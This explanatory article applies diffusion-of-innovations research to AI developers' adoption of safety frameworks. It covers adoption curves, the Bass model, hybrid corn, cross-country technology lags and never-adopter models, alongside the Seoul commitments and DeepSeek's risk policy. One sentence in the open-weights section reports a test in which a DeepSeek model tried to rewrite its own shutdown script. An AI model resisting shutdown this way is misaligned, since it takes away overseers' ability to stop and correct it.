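# Late adopters of AI safety standards: what the spread of earlier technologies predicts for laggard developers

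## What is a late-adopter tail, and which AI safety standards does it concern?

The diffusion of innovations is the process by which a new technology, practice or rule spreads through the people, firms or states that could adopt it. Sociologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied it since the 1940s, in cases from hybrid corn to hospital scanners. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as fewer non-adopters remain. The late-adopter tail is the last part of that process, when a few adopt long after most others have.

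Since September 2023, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have been adopting policies on severe risks from their own models, and these policies have spread in this way. Many leading developers now have one. Others adopted one late or still have none, and the spread of earlier technologies and rules offers some basis for predicting what they will do.

### The adoption curve

An adoption curve plots the share of a population that has adopted by each date. Suppose 20 firms could adopt a new safety standard.

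| Year since the standard appeared | Firms adopting that year | Adopters so far | Share of the 20 | Adoption rate among firms still without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 50% | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 85% | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 17 | 85% | 0 of 3 in each year |
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 90% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
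| 10 | 0 | 18 | 90% | 0 of 2 |

Plotting the fourth column gives the adoption curve, which has the stretched S shape that diffusion researchers usually find. A firm's adoption lag is the time from the standard's first appearance to the firm's adoption of it. Among the firms here that adopted, the lag ranges from one year to nine. The adoption rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that a firm still without the standard adopts it in the next year. This rate can rise even when the number of new adopters falls. Only two firms adopted in year 5, compared with six in year 3, but the adoption rate was slightly higher because only five firms were left to adopt. A falling number of adoptions therefore does not by itself show that the remaining firms are reluctant.

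A fall in the adoption rate itself is better evidence of reluctance. Over years 3 to 5, about 42% of the firms still without the standard adopted it each year. Had that rate held, each of the three firms left at the end of year 5 would have had only about a 7% chance of still being without the standard five years later, yet two of them were. Waiting times are heavy-tailed when very long waits are much more common than a constant adoption rate would produce. Three firms are too few to establish this pattern, but it is the one to look for in a larger population.

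For the two firms without the standard at the end of year 10, we know only that the adoption lag exceeds ten years (statisticians call such observations right-censored). Leaving them out makes diffusion look faster than it was. The 18 adopters waited 3.6 years on average, but the average for all 20 firms rises to 4.4 years if the other two adopt in year 12 and to 6.2 if they adopt in year 30. If they never adopt, there is no average. In every case, half the firms had adopted after three years, so that figure is safe to report early but contains no information about the tail. The table also cannot show whether the two firms are merely slow or are never-adopters, firms that will never adopt the standard.

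A firm that has not adopted a new technology may only be putting off the decision. In the review *Innovation and Diffusion*, Hall (2004) argues that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and deciding later. The benefits arrive over years, while much of the cost comes at the start and cannot be recovered, so a firm unsure of the benefits has a reason to wait. Because that cost is sunk, adopters also seldom abandon the technology. Hall makes an exception for fads, which are widely adopted and then dropped, and thinks they are more likely with medical or business practices than with physical products. A published safety policy is a practice, and a developer can presumably withdraw or weaken one at little expense, so adoption of AI safety standards could fall as well as rise.

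### Why "laggard" is no measure of lateness

The usual names for early and late adopters come from the sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) says that adoption dates tend towards a bell curve around the average date, because each new adopter passes the idea on to peers until few remain to be told. He divided the curve at set numbers of standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely values spread). The first 2.5% of adopters are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority and the next 34% the late majority. The rest, who adopt more than one standard deviation later than the average, are laggards.

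That makes the laggards 16% of adopters by definition, since 16% of any bell curve lies beyond that point. They could begin six months after the average adopter or ten years after, depending on the standard deviation, so the percentage doesn't measure the length of the tail. Rogers presented the categories as "ideal types" with no sharp breaks between them, and acknowledged that the scheme leaves out non-adopters. In the invented example, only the firm that adopted in year 9 would be a laggard under Rogers's cutoff, and the two firms still without the standard would have no category.

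Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, objected that Rogers gave no reason why the categories should be the same size for every product. They replaced the bell curve with a model by the marketing scholar Frank Bass. If *F* is the share that has adopted, the Bass model makes adoption grow as

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*),

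where *p* stands for outside influence, such as advertising, and *q* for the influence of people who have already adopted. The term (1 − *F*) is the share still without the product, so the adoption rate is *p* + *qF*, and it climbs as adoption spreads. Mahajan and colleagues then set the start of the laggard period at the point where the decline in new adoptions stops steepening and begins to level off. On a bell curve that point lies exactly one standard deviation after the average, so the logic is the same as Rogers's.

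Across 11 consumer products, laggards made up between 21.4% and 23.5% of adopters. The range is narrow largely because the formula for the laggard share, ½(1 + *p*/*q*)(1 − 1/√3), cannot fall below about 21%. The length of a tail has to be read from the dates, which varied far more. Laggards were roughly 22% of adopters for both record players and electric refrigerators, but Mahajan and colleagues put the start of the laggard period at 6.7 years for record players and 26.3 years for refrigerators. The refrigerator data covered only 21 years, so the model's estimate falls after the data ended.

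### The three AI safety norms

Three norms have begun to spread among AI developers: publishing a safety framework, reporting publicly on each model's safety, and allowing outside tests or audits.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, compares twelve such policies. Most define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous without further protection. They also tend to cover protecting the model from theft, safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting deployment or development. For example, a model crosses the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to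 deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

Public safety reporting concerns particular models. A model card describes what one model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the filters and tools around the model. In a framework, a developer makes promises about its models in general, and readers can look in the cards for signs that it kept them.

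In outside testing, people the developer does not employ examine the model. They may work for a government institute or an independent evaluator, or belong to a "red team" that attacks the model to expose its failures. An audit looks inside the company to check whether its practice matches its policy.

A developer may meet one of these norms and not another, so it can be late on outside testing and early on frameworks. Adoption also varies in depth, which is how fully a developer carries out a standard. In symbolic adoption, a developer takes on a standard in name but changes its practice little. An adoption curve based on counts of published documents does not distinguish symbolic adopters from thorough ones.

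All three norms appear in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA, 2024). They were to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe how they would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

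The wording on the other two norms is looser. Signatories affirmed that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations and would use both internal and external red teams, but they set no date for either. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, which allows a signatory to involve no outsiders. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

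Sixteen organisations signed at first. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Four more joined later: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported their addition on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit in France opened.

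### Three kinds of laggard developer

A laggard developer is one that still has not met a safety norm after most of its peers have. Developers become laggards in different ways, which affects what one should expect of them.

Some companies promised to adopt a safety standard and did not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories of the Seoul commitments without a framework as of December 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. These companies had publicly accepted the norm and had a date to meet, so ignorance of the standard does not explain their delay.

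A capable developer may also never have promised anything. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 in January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and it is not among the twenty Seoul signatories. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a risk management policy that names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its four areas of concern (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026). If a summary counts as a safety framework, DeepSeek's adoption lag was a little over three years, counted from September 2023.

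Then there are small developers that no rule covers. The Seoul text applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and California's law on frontier AI requires only "large frontier developers" to publish a framework. A small company below both thresholds can publish nothing without violating either. The Seoul threshold also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a small developer can release a model whose capabilities would have counted as frontier a few years earlier and still fall outside the commitments.

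The size of the AI tail depends on who counts as a potential adopter, and it is hard to say whether these small developers should. Twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%, had published a framework by December 2025. If everyone who trains and releases a model counts, the share is far lower and nearly all of them are "late".

### Open weights

Many developers outside the best-known companies release open-weight models, which means they post the models' weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that a model uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests.

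Some protections are part of the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate programs on the provider's computers that screen requests and answers or watch for suspicious use. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not those programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a user can undo the refusals with further training, nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, and the developer cannot make users install a later fix.

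In a recent test by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). DeepSeek's new policy takes account of this difference. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will test every model without server-side safeguards before releasing it openly, and approval for its hosted service will not extend to a release of the weights.

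Open-weight developers are not necessarily laggards. Meta, for example, has released the weights of its Llama models and published a safety framework. Open weights also make outside testing easier in one respect, because researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission. But they usually do so after release, when a bad result can no longer stop the model from spreading.

### A delay or a refusal?

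It is not yet known whether all the developers in the AI tail will eventually adopt safety standards or some never will. If they are only late, some will adopt each year and the curve will slowly approach 100%, so the important question is how much harm their models could do in the meantime. If some will never adopt, the curve will level off below 100% and stay there unless someone changes the terms on which those developers operate.

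Late adopters and developers that never adopt look identical at first. Until 3 December 2026 an observer could have put DeepSeek in either group, and AI safety frameworks have existed for barely longer than DeepSeek's lag. Whether a laggard eventually adopts may also depend on what kind of laggard it is. A signatory that missed its deadline can still keep its promise, but a small developer outside every rule isn't late until someone extends a norm to it.

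## How late do the last adopters of a technology come?

DeepSeek's lag of just over three years is short compared with most technology lags economists have measured. On average, a new technology has reached a country around 40 years after its invention. The end of the adoption curve is harder to measure than the average lag, and the best-known study of diffusion left most of it out.

### Hybrid corn

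Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed, in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Seed producers make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of corn, and Griliches put its yield at 15 to 20% above that of ordinary seed. He fitted each area's figures with a logistic curve, the standard S shape:

*P* = *K* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*)))

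*P* is the share of acreage planted with hybrids in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling where the curve flattens, *b* is the speed of adoption, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Griliches dated the start of adoption to the year an area reached a tenth of its ceiling.

Adoption started in Iowa in about 1936, with a speed of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%. It started in Georgia in about 1948, with a speed of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%. Acreage goes from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years at a speed of 1 and in eight years at 0.5. Iowa reached 90% of its ceiling in about 1940 and Georgia about 17 years later, according to a calculation from these parameters that Griliches did not make. Twelve of those 17 years come from Georgia's later start and about five from its slower uptake.

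The South started late because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to areas dense with corn, where they expected the most profit. An adoption lag measured from when a technology first appears anywhere therefore includes years when some adopters had nothing suitable to adopt.

Profit also explained much of the difference in speed. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so a farmer with good land gained more bushels per acre, and one with more acres of corn gained more in total. Corn acres per farm and pre-hybrid yields together accounted for about two thirds of the variation between states in speed and about 70% in ceilings.

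Where adoption levels off below 100%, the remaining hold-outs may be slow or may never adopt. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that hybrids levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% of acreage in western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, because the seed did not pay on poor, dry land. But he also noted that these ceilings change when better hybrids or better markets arrive, so farmers who seem unlikely ever to adopt may be rejecting only the version then on sale.

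Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, disputes the role of profit, arguing that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He credits early adoption to a government publicity campaign and the next wave to drought. His objection matters more for early adoption than for late adoption, because he agrees that later hybrids were better. In field trials of varieties introduced between 1934 and 1989, yields rose by 1.16 bushels per acre with each later year of introduction. Late adopters therefore got a better product than early adopters, and by 1960 hybrids covered 96.3% of U.S. corn acreage.

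The logistic fits are excellent for the middle of the curve but contain little information about the tail. Griliches chose each ceiling by eye, adjusting it until the points fell on a straight line on special graph paper. He then discarded every observation above 95% of that ceiling because such values are prone to large errors. The fits also track the share of acres planted with hybrids rather than the share of farmers using them. Almost no farmer planted only hybrids the first time, so a rising share of acres reflects both new adopters and earlier ones planting more.

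### From farms to countries

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries across 200 years. Its measures, such as telephones per person, rise both when more people adopt a technology and when existing adopters use it more. Economists call how much existing adopters use a technology the intensive margin, or depth of adoption.

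The logistic curve often fits poorly once the data include depth, meaning how intensively a technology is used. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) describes a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs in which the logistic fitted badly in 53% of cases, most often because the ceiling kept rising. The share of people with a telephone cannot exceed 100%, but the number of telephones per person has no natural maximum, so adoption measured this way has no completion date.

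Comin and colleagues found that, for a typical technology, adoption levels varied across countries about five times as much as income per person. These differences shrank by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. They shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

### Reading lag and depth from one curve

These data seldom show directly when a technology arrived in a country, so economists infer the date from the shape of later use. If one plots the logarithm of a country's electricity output against time, the curve rises steeply and then settles into steadier growth. The curves for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya look like copies of a single curve, moved to the right and down by different amounts. Comin and Mestieri write this as

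*y* = *β*₁ + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃ ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*),

where *y* is the logarithm of output produced with the technology, *τ* is the year of its invention and *D* is the country's adoption lag.

A larger *D* moves the curve to the right, and one can detect this shift from the curve's bend. The last term grows at a rate of *β*₃ divided by the number of years since the technology arrived in a country. If a technology invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1950, that term is growing five times as fast in the second country in 1960. A curve that is still steep long after the invention therefore indicates a late arrival.

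Depth is the vertical shift, *β*₁. If two countries' curves bend at the same time but lie at different heights, the technology reached both countries at the same time, and one has used less of it ever since. The full model also controls for national income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

The method assumes that a technology's curve bends in the same way everywhere. Comin and Hobijn found the data consistent with this assumption for 69% of the pairs. The estimated lag is less reliable for the other 31%.

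### How long is the tail?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri estimated 44 years for 25 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three studies share much of their data and method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

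Unlike these averages, the percentiles that Fink and colleagues report describe the tail. The table gives the number of years from invention until half, 90% and 99% of the countries in their sample had the technology.

| Technology (year of invention) | Countries | Half | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (1876) | 49 | 54 | 92 | 111 |
| Electricity (1882) | 73 | 54 | 71 | 89 |
| Cars (1885) | 60 | 34 | 66 | 103 |
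| Passenger aviation (1903) | 39 | 24 | 53 | 71 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 63 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Internet (1983) | 43 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| All 31 technologies | – | 36 | 81 | 176 |

Two technologies can have similar average adoption lags but differ widely in how late their last adopters come. Telephones and electricity each took 54 years to reach half the countries, and their average lags were almost equal (51 and 49 years), but telephones took 21 years longer than electricity to reach 90%.

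These lags are long but not heavy-tailed. Under a constant adoption rate, the 90% lag would be 3.3 times the median. None of the 31 technologies has a ratio above about 2.2, based on figures from Fink and colleagues, who do not make this comparison themselves. The result is the same when lags are measured from the point when the first tenth of countries had adopted, instead of from invention. Countries still without a technology seem to have become more likely to adopt it over time.

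That result depends on which countries are in the sample. A country that never used a technology has no curve to fit, so the method leaves it out. Fink and colleagues also kept only estimates that were precise and plausible, which left 1,275 of 2,233 country-technology pairs and, for telephones, only 49 of 139 countries. The discarded countries were not necessarily the latest adopters, because in earlier work by Comin and Mestieri, most of the implausible estimates came from records that began after the first phase of diffusion. But a sample with so many gaps is weak evidence about the last adopters.

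The same countries tend to be the last to adopt each technology. Comin and colleagues found that countries' rankings by level of adoption are very highly correlated across technologies. In the newer estimates, African countries typically received a technology 10 to 50 years or more after the global average. But Fink and colleagues found that differences between countries alone explain about 28% of the variation in lags, while differences between technologies alone explain about 58%. An adopter's record is therefore a fair guide to when it will adopt relative to others, but a poorer guide to how many years it will take.

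### Arrival caught up, depth did not

Over two centuries, the last countries to adopt new technologies have come to adopt them much sooner after invention. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) reports that the spread in adoption lags between countries shrank by two years for every decade later that a technology was invented, but that gaps in how intensively countries used the technologies did not close.

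Comin and Mestieri's 2013 estimates imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 39 years to reach Western countries and 88 to reach others. For one invented in 1983, the lag was 10 to 11 years in Western countries and about 14 elsewhere. Between those two invention dates, depth of use outside the West fell from about 68% of the Western level to about 28%. (These figures are calculated here from the paper's published coefficients.) Non-Western countries therefore got newer technologies almost as soon as Western ones, but used them less, relative to the West, than they had used older technologies.

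This is consistent with the convergence of 4% a year, which describes countries closing a gap within one technology over time, whereas the trends in depth compare older technologies with newer ones. The effect of a late arrival on the height of the curve also fades over time, while the effect of a vertical shift persists.

Fink and colleagues put average depth in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones, though a regression in the same paper gives 44%. They found an exception in mobile networks, where developing economies reached 110% of the advanced level for second-generation (2G) networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They take this as evidence that poorer countries skipped fixed lines and leapt ahead. But these three figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Average depth for cellphones themselves was only 43%, so the network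 figures are poor evidence that depth is now catching up.

### What the samples leave out

Fink and colleagues followed Comin and Mestieri in choosing technologies that rich and poor countries alike had widely adopted, which excluded any that stalled halfway. The lags therefore show how late the last adopters come when nearly everyone eventually adopts. They don't measure how often adoption becomes that widespread.

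The shortest lags need particular caution. The first 4G network opened in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no 4G lag in them could exceed 14 years, even if some countries take longer. Any average for AI safety frameworks, which are only three years old, would have the same bias. Some estimates also seem to reflect when record-keeping began. The electric-car series starts in 2010, 37 years after the prototype that Fink and colleagues count as the invention, and the median lag is also 37 years. The median lags for 2G and 4G likewise correspond to the first year of their data. Nearly half the countries have a tractor lag of 69 years, which would mean that tractors reached all of them in the same year, 1961.

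A country's lag also measures something different from a company's. It ends when some of the country's producers start to use the technology, so even a lag of 81 years does not include the further wait until the last farm or factory adopts it. The country averages don't show which firm or farmer will be last either. Griliches thought that education, status and personality might matter for individuals, even though they explained little of the difference between states.

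Finally, these technologies were generally profitable for the people who used them. In Kansas, the estimated return on the extra cost of hybrid seed was 300 to 1,000%, and adoption still took years. A developer that adopts a safety standard bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so the last adopters are likely to have a weaker financial incentive than corn farmers did.

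## Why do a few adopters take so much longer than the rest?

Some firms would adopt late even if every firm were equally willing. Suppose each firm that hasn't adopted a standard has a 50% chance of doing so in the coming year. Out of 1,000 firms, about eight will remain after seven years by chance alone. Those eight are no different from the others, so about half of them will adopt in the eighth year. Statisticians call this a thin tail, because the number of remaining firms shrinks by the same proportion every year. A longer tail must have another cause, and the possible causes lead to different predictions about what the remaining firms will do next.

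### Contagion

In contagion models, a firm adopts after contact with firms that already have. The simplest is the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. If *F* is the share of firms that have adopted, then

d*F*/d*t* = *qF*(1 − *F*).

*F* and (1 − *F*) multiply because each new adoption requires an adopter to meet a non-adopter. The adoption rate among firms still without the standard is *qF*. It is tiny at first, when there are few adopters to learn from, and climbs towards *q* as adoption nears 100%.

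The Bass model adds outside influence, *p*, which makes the adoption rate *p* + *qF*. If nobody has adopted at time zero, the solution is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)).

The model reduces to the logistic when *p* = 0 and to a constant adoption rate when *q* = 0. The online notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, which summarise marketing research, give average estimates of 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*.

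If *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4, for example, half the population adopts within 9.1 years, 90% within 14.4, 99% within 20.3 and 99.9% within 25.9. The last two steps each cut the number of hold-outs by a factor of ten, and they take almost the same time (5.8 and 5.6 years). This is because the share of remaining firms that adopt each year has nearly stopped rising by then, at about a third. The tail is therefore thin, as one would expect if contact is all that matters, since the last hold-outs are surrounded by adopters.

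Making early adopters more or less influential does not change this. One extension of the Bass model replaces *F* in the adoption rate with *F*^δ, which moves the peak of adoption earlier or later. But *F*^δ still approaches 1 as adoption spreads, so the last adopters arrive at the same rate as before.

A more doubtful assumption is that every firm has equal contact with the adopters. A firm that works in another language or sells to different customers may rarely deal with them, which would make it less likely than its peers to adopt at any given time, perhaps permanently.

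### Mixed adoption rates

Suppose that each firm has its own constant adoption rate, λ, whatever other firms do. The chance that a firm with rate λ is still without the standard at time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). The share of all firms still without it is the average of this quantity over the population. To calculate the average, one needs to know how the rates vary, and a common choice is the gamma distribution:

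*g*(λ) = *b*^*a* λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ) / Γ(*a*).

Here *a* sets the shape of the distribution, *b* sets the time scale, and Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The share not yet adopted is then

*S*(*t*) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) *g*(λ) dλ = (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a* = (1 + *t*/*b*)^(−*a*).

Multiplying *g*(λ) by e^(−λ*t*) changes the exponent from −*b*λ to −(*b* + *t*)λ. The result is another gamma curve, with *b* + *t* in place of *b*, multiplied by (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a*. The area under the new gamma curve is 1, so the integral equals the multiplier.

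Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the equivalence of two common mixture models for duration data*, give this derivation and note that researchers have used the same formula for the lengths of jobs, strikes and wars. The formula is a power law, so once *t* is much larger than *b*, each doubling of the waiting time cuts the remaining share by about the same factor. With a single constant rate, the remaining share instead falls by the same factor over any fixed number of years.

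The difference is large even in a simple case. Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 year, so that the share remaining after *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*) and the median wait is one year. The comparison is with a population that has the same median wait but in which everyone has the same rate.

| Share adopted | Mixed rates | Same rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1 year |
| 90% | 9 years | 3.3 years |
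| 99% | 99 years | 6.6 years |
| 99.9% | 999 years | 10 years |

In the mixed population, the average adoption rate among those still waiting is *a*/(*b* + *t*). It starts at 1 per year and falls to 0.5 after one year, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. The average falls because the firms with high rates have adopted and left the slower ones behind, even though no firm has become more reluctant.

The same thing happens with only two kinds of firm. If 50 eager firms each have an 80% chance of adopting each year and 50 slow ones each have a 10% chance, the average chance is 45% in the first year. By the second year, about 10 eager and 45 slow firms have yet to adopt, and the average among them is 23%. After three years almost all the eager firms have adopted, and the average among the rest is about 11%.

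A falling adoption rate is evidence that the remaining firms are less willing to adopt than the earlier adopters were, but not that any firm has become less willing over time. If each firm adopts only once, the adoption curve alone cannot show whether the rate fell because the eager firms had already adopted or because every firm gradually lost interest.

With two kinds of firm, the average rate stops falling at 10%, and the tail is thin from then on. A power law requires some firms with rates very close to zero, and more of them when *a* is smaller. When *a* is 1 or less, the average wait is infinite, although every firm adopts eventually. When *a* is large, all firms have nearly the same rate. The time to 90% adoption is nine times the median at *a* = 1 and 5.2 times at *a* = 2, approaching 3.3 as *a* grows. The ratios for past technologies across countries were all below 3.3, so constant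 rates that differ between firms cannot explain those lags by themselves.

Differences in adoption rates do seem to matter among shoppers. *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models* (Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski, 1998) compared eight models on 19 datasets of first purchases of packaged goods. Models that let buyers differ in their purchasing rates tended to forecast better, and models without an S-shaped curve did better than more complex ones. But trying a new drink costs a shopper little, and the choice barely depends on what competitors do, so firms deciding on an expensive new practice may behave differently.

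### Thresholds

A firm may also wait because adoption would not yet be profitable. Paul David's work on the nineteenth-century mechanical reaper, as Hall describes it, gives an example. A reaper was a fixed cost, so it was profitable only on a farm above a certain size. British farmers adopted it later than American ones partly because their fields were small and divided by hedgerows. Stephen Davies later applied similar reasoning to industrial firms.

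Let a firm's size be *s*, its benefit from adopting *vs*, and the cost of adoption at time *t* be *C*(*t*). The firm adopts once *vs* is at least *C*(*t*), which means once its size is at least *C*(*t*)/*v*. If *G*(*x*) is the share of firms smaller than *x*, the share still without the technology is

*G*(*C*(*t*)/*v*).

When most firms are medium-sized, a steadily falling cost produces an S-shaped adoption curve, even if no firm learns from or imitates another. A few very large firms adopt early, many medium-sized ones follow, and a few small ones come last.

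The last firms may adopt late or never, depending on how far the cost falls. Suppose adoption costs $1 million at first and becomes 20% cheaper each year, and the firm with the least to gain would gain $10,000. That firm adopts last, after about 21 years. If the cost instead stops falling at $100,000, a little over ten years in, firms that would gain less than that never adopt. The two adoption curves are identical until then, so even a perfect record of the first ten years could not show whether the remaining firms would ever adopt.

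In an intermediate case, the cost of adoption falls in inverse proportion to time, so it keeps falling but more and more slowly. A firm that benefits a tenth as much as another then waits ten times as long to adopt. With enough small firms, the distribution of adoption times develops a heavy tail.

The cost of adoption can stop falling because the technology is only part of the expense. Hall cites an estimate that adopting networked computer systems cost about ten times as much as the hardware, since firms also had to train staff and reorganise work. Even free hardware would have cut that cost by only about a tenth. The benefit of switching can also shrink if the older technology improves. Sailing ships, for example, became much more productive in the nineteenth century while steam was replacing them.

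Slow firms in a mixed population have some chance of adopting every year, whereas these hold-outs have none while they remain below their threshold, however long they wait. A subsidy or a cheaper version can lead them to adopt at once.

### Waiting for other firms, or for evidence

A firm's threshold for adopting can also depend on other firms' choices. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, distinguishes three processes: contagion; social influence, in which people adopt once enough others have; and social learning, in which the results of earlier adopters persuade them. All three can produce an S-shaped curve in a population whose members differ, but the curve's detailed shape depends on the process.

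If adoption spreads only by contagion, the number of new adoptions must start to fall by the time half the population has adopted. That number depends on the product *F*(1 − *F*), where *F* is the share that has already adopted, and the product is largest when *F* is one half. Differences between firms can only make the peak come earlier, because the most easily persuaded firms adopt first. If adoption is still speeding up at 60%, something besides contagion must be contributing.

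Social influence can produce such late acceleration. Let *H*(*F*) be the share of firms willing to adopt once a share *F* of all firms has done so. If willing firms act at rate λ, then

d*F*/d*t* = λ(*H*(*F*) − *F*).

Adoption speeds up where many firms' thresholds are close together, which may be well past the halfway mark. It stops when *H*(*F*) = *F*, meaning that every firm willing to adopt at the current level has already done so. If 80 of 100 firms have adopted and each of the other 20 is waiting for 85 to do so, adoption stays at 80 indefinitely, even though none of the 20 objects to the standard. If five of them adopted for some other reason, the remaining 15 would follow.

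Under social learning, firms wait for evidence, so *H* depends on the adopters' accumulated experience rather than their current number. Adoption starts slowly because a few adopters produce little evidence. The percentage growth in adopters can then rise for a while, whereas under contagion it can only fall.

A pause late in the spread of a standard could be permanent under social influence but temporary under social learning. If adoption pauses at 80 firms, those firms still add 80 firm-years of experience every year. A sceptic who wants ten times as much evidence as most will eventually have it, and will adopt if the results are good.

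Some of these marks appear in the first half of the curve, so a researcher can look for them before the tail develops. But they are hard to detect in a small population. With only 20 firms that could adopt, two or three chance delays can move the peak from one side of the halfway point to the other.

### Never-adopters

All the tails so far could in principle coexist with a group that will not adopt at all. If *n* is the share of never-adopters, and *S*(*t*) is the share of the other firms still waiting at time *t*, the total share without the standard is

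*n* + (1 − *n*)*S*(*t*).

As *S*(*t*) falls to zero, this quantity falls to *n* and stays there. Electric motors in American manufacturing seem to have followed this pattern. They supplied about 4% of factory horsepower in 1898 and levelled off at around 90% some four decades later. Hall suggests this was presumably because other motors suited some specialised uses better.

Medical statisticians have used the same formula since the mid-twentieth century, with relapse or death in place of adoption. Patients cured by treatment correspond to the never-adopters, so the formula is called a cure model. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model is for describing proportions in a population, not for classifying individuals. Applied to firms, it could indicate, for example, that a tenth will never adopt, but not which ones.

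### Slow or never?

Data on a new juice, which the researchers call Kiwi Bubbles, show how similar a heavy tail and a group of never-adopters can look. In a test market, 101 of 1,499 households bought the juice in the first 24 weeks. Fader and colleagues fitted the gamma mixture to these purchases and estimated *a* as 0.050 and *b* as about 8 weeks. Under that model, every household eventually buys the juice.

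Fader and Hardie (2005), in *The value of simple models in new product forecasting and customer-base analysis*, used a model for the same product that assumes some households will never buy and the rest all have the same constant rate of buying. They called it "almost as good" at forecasting. Our fit of that model to the 24 weeks of data implies that 91.5% of households will never buy and the other 8.5% buy at a rate of 0.066 a week.

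| | Mixed rates | Never-adopters plus one constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Households that never buy | 0% | 91.5% |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −681.4 | −680.9 |
| Expected buyers by week 24 (actual: 101) | 101 | 101 |
| Expected buyers by week 52 | 144 | 123 |
| Expected buyers after ten years | about 280 | 127 |

The two models differ greatly in the top row, but they fit the first 24 weeks almost equally well, with the never-adopter model very slightly ahead. Later purchases favoured the mixed-rate model, whose forecasts Fader and colleagues checked up to week 52 and describe as quite accurate. The fit at week 24 could not have shown that this model would forecast better.

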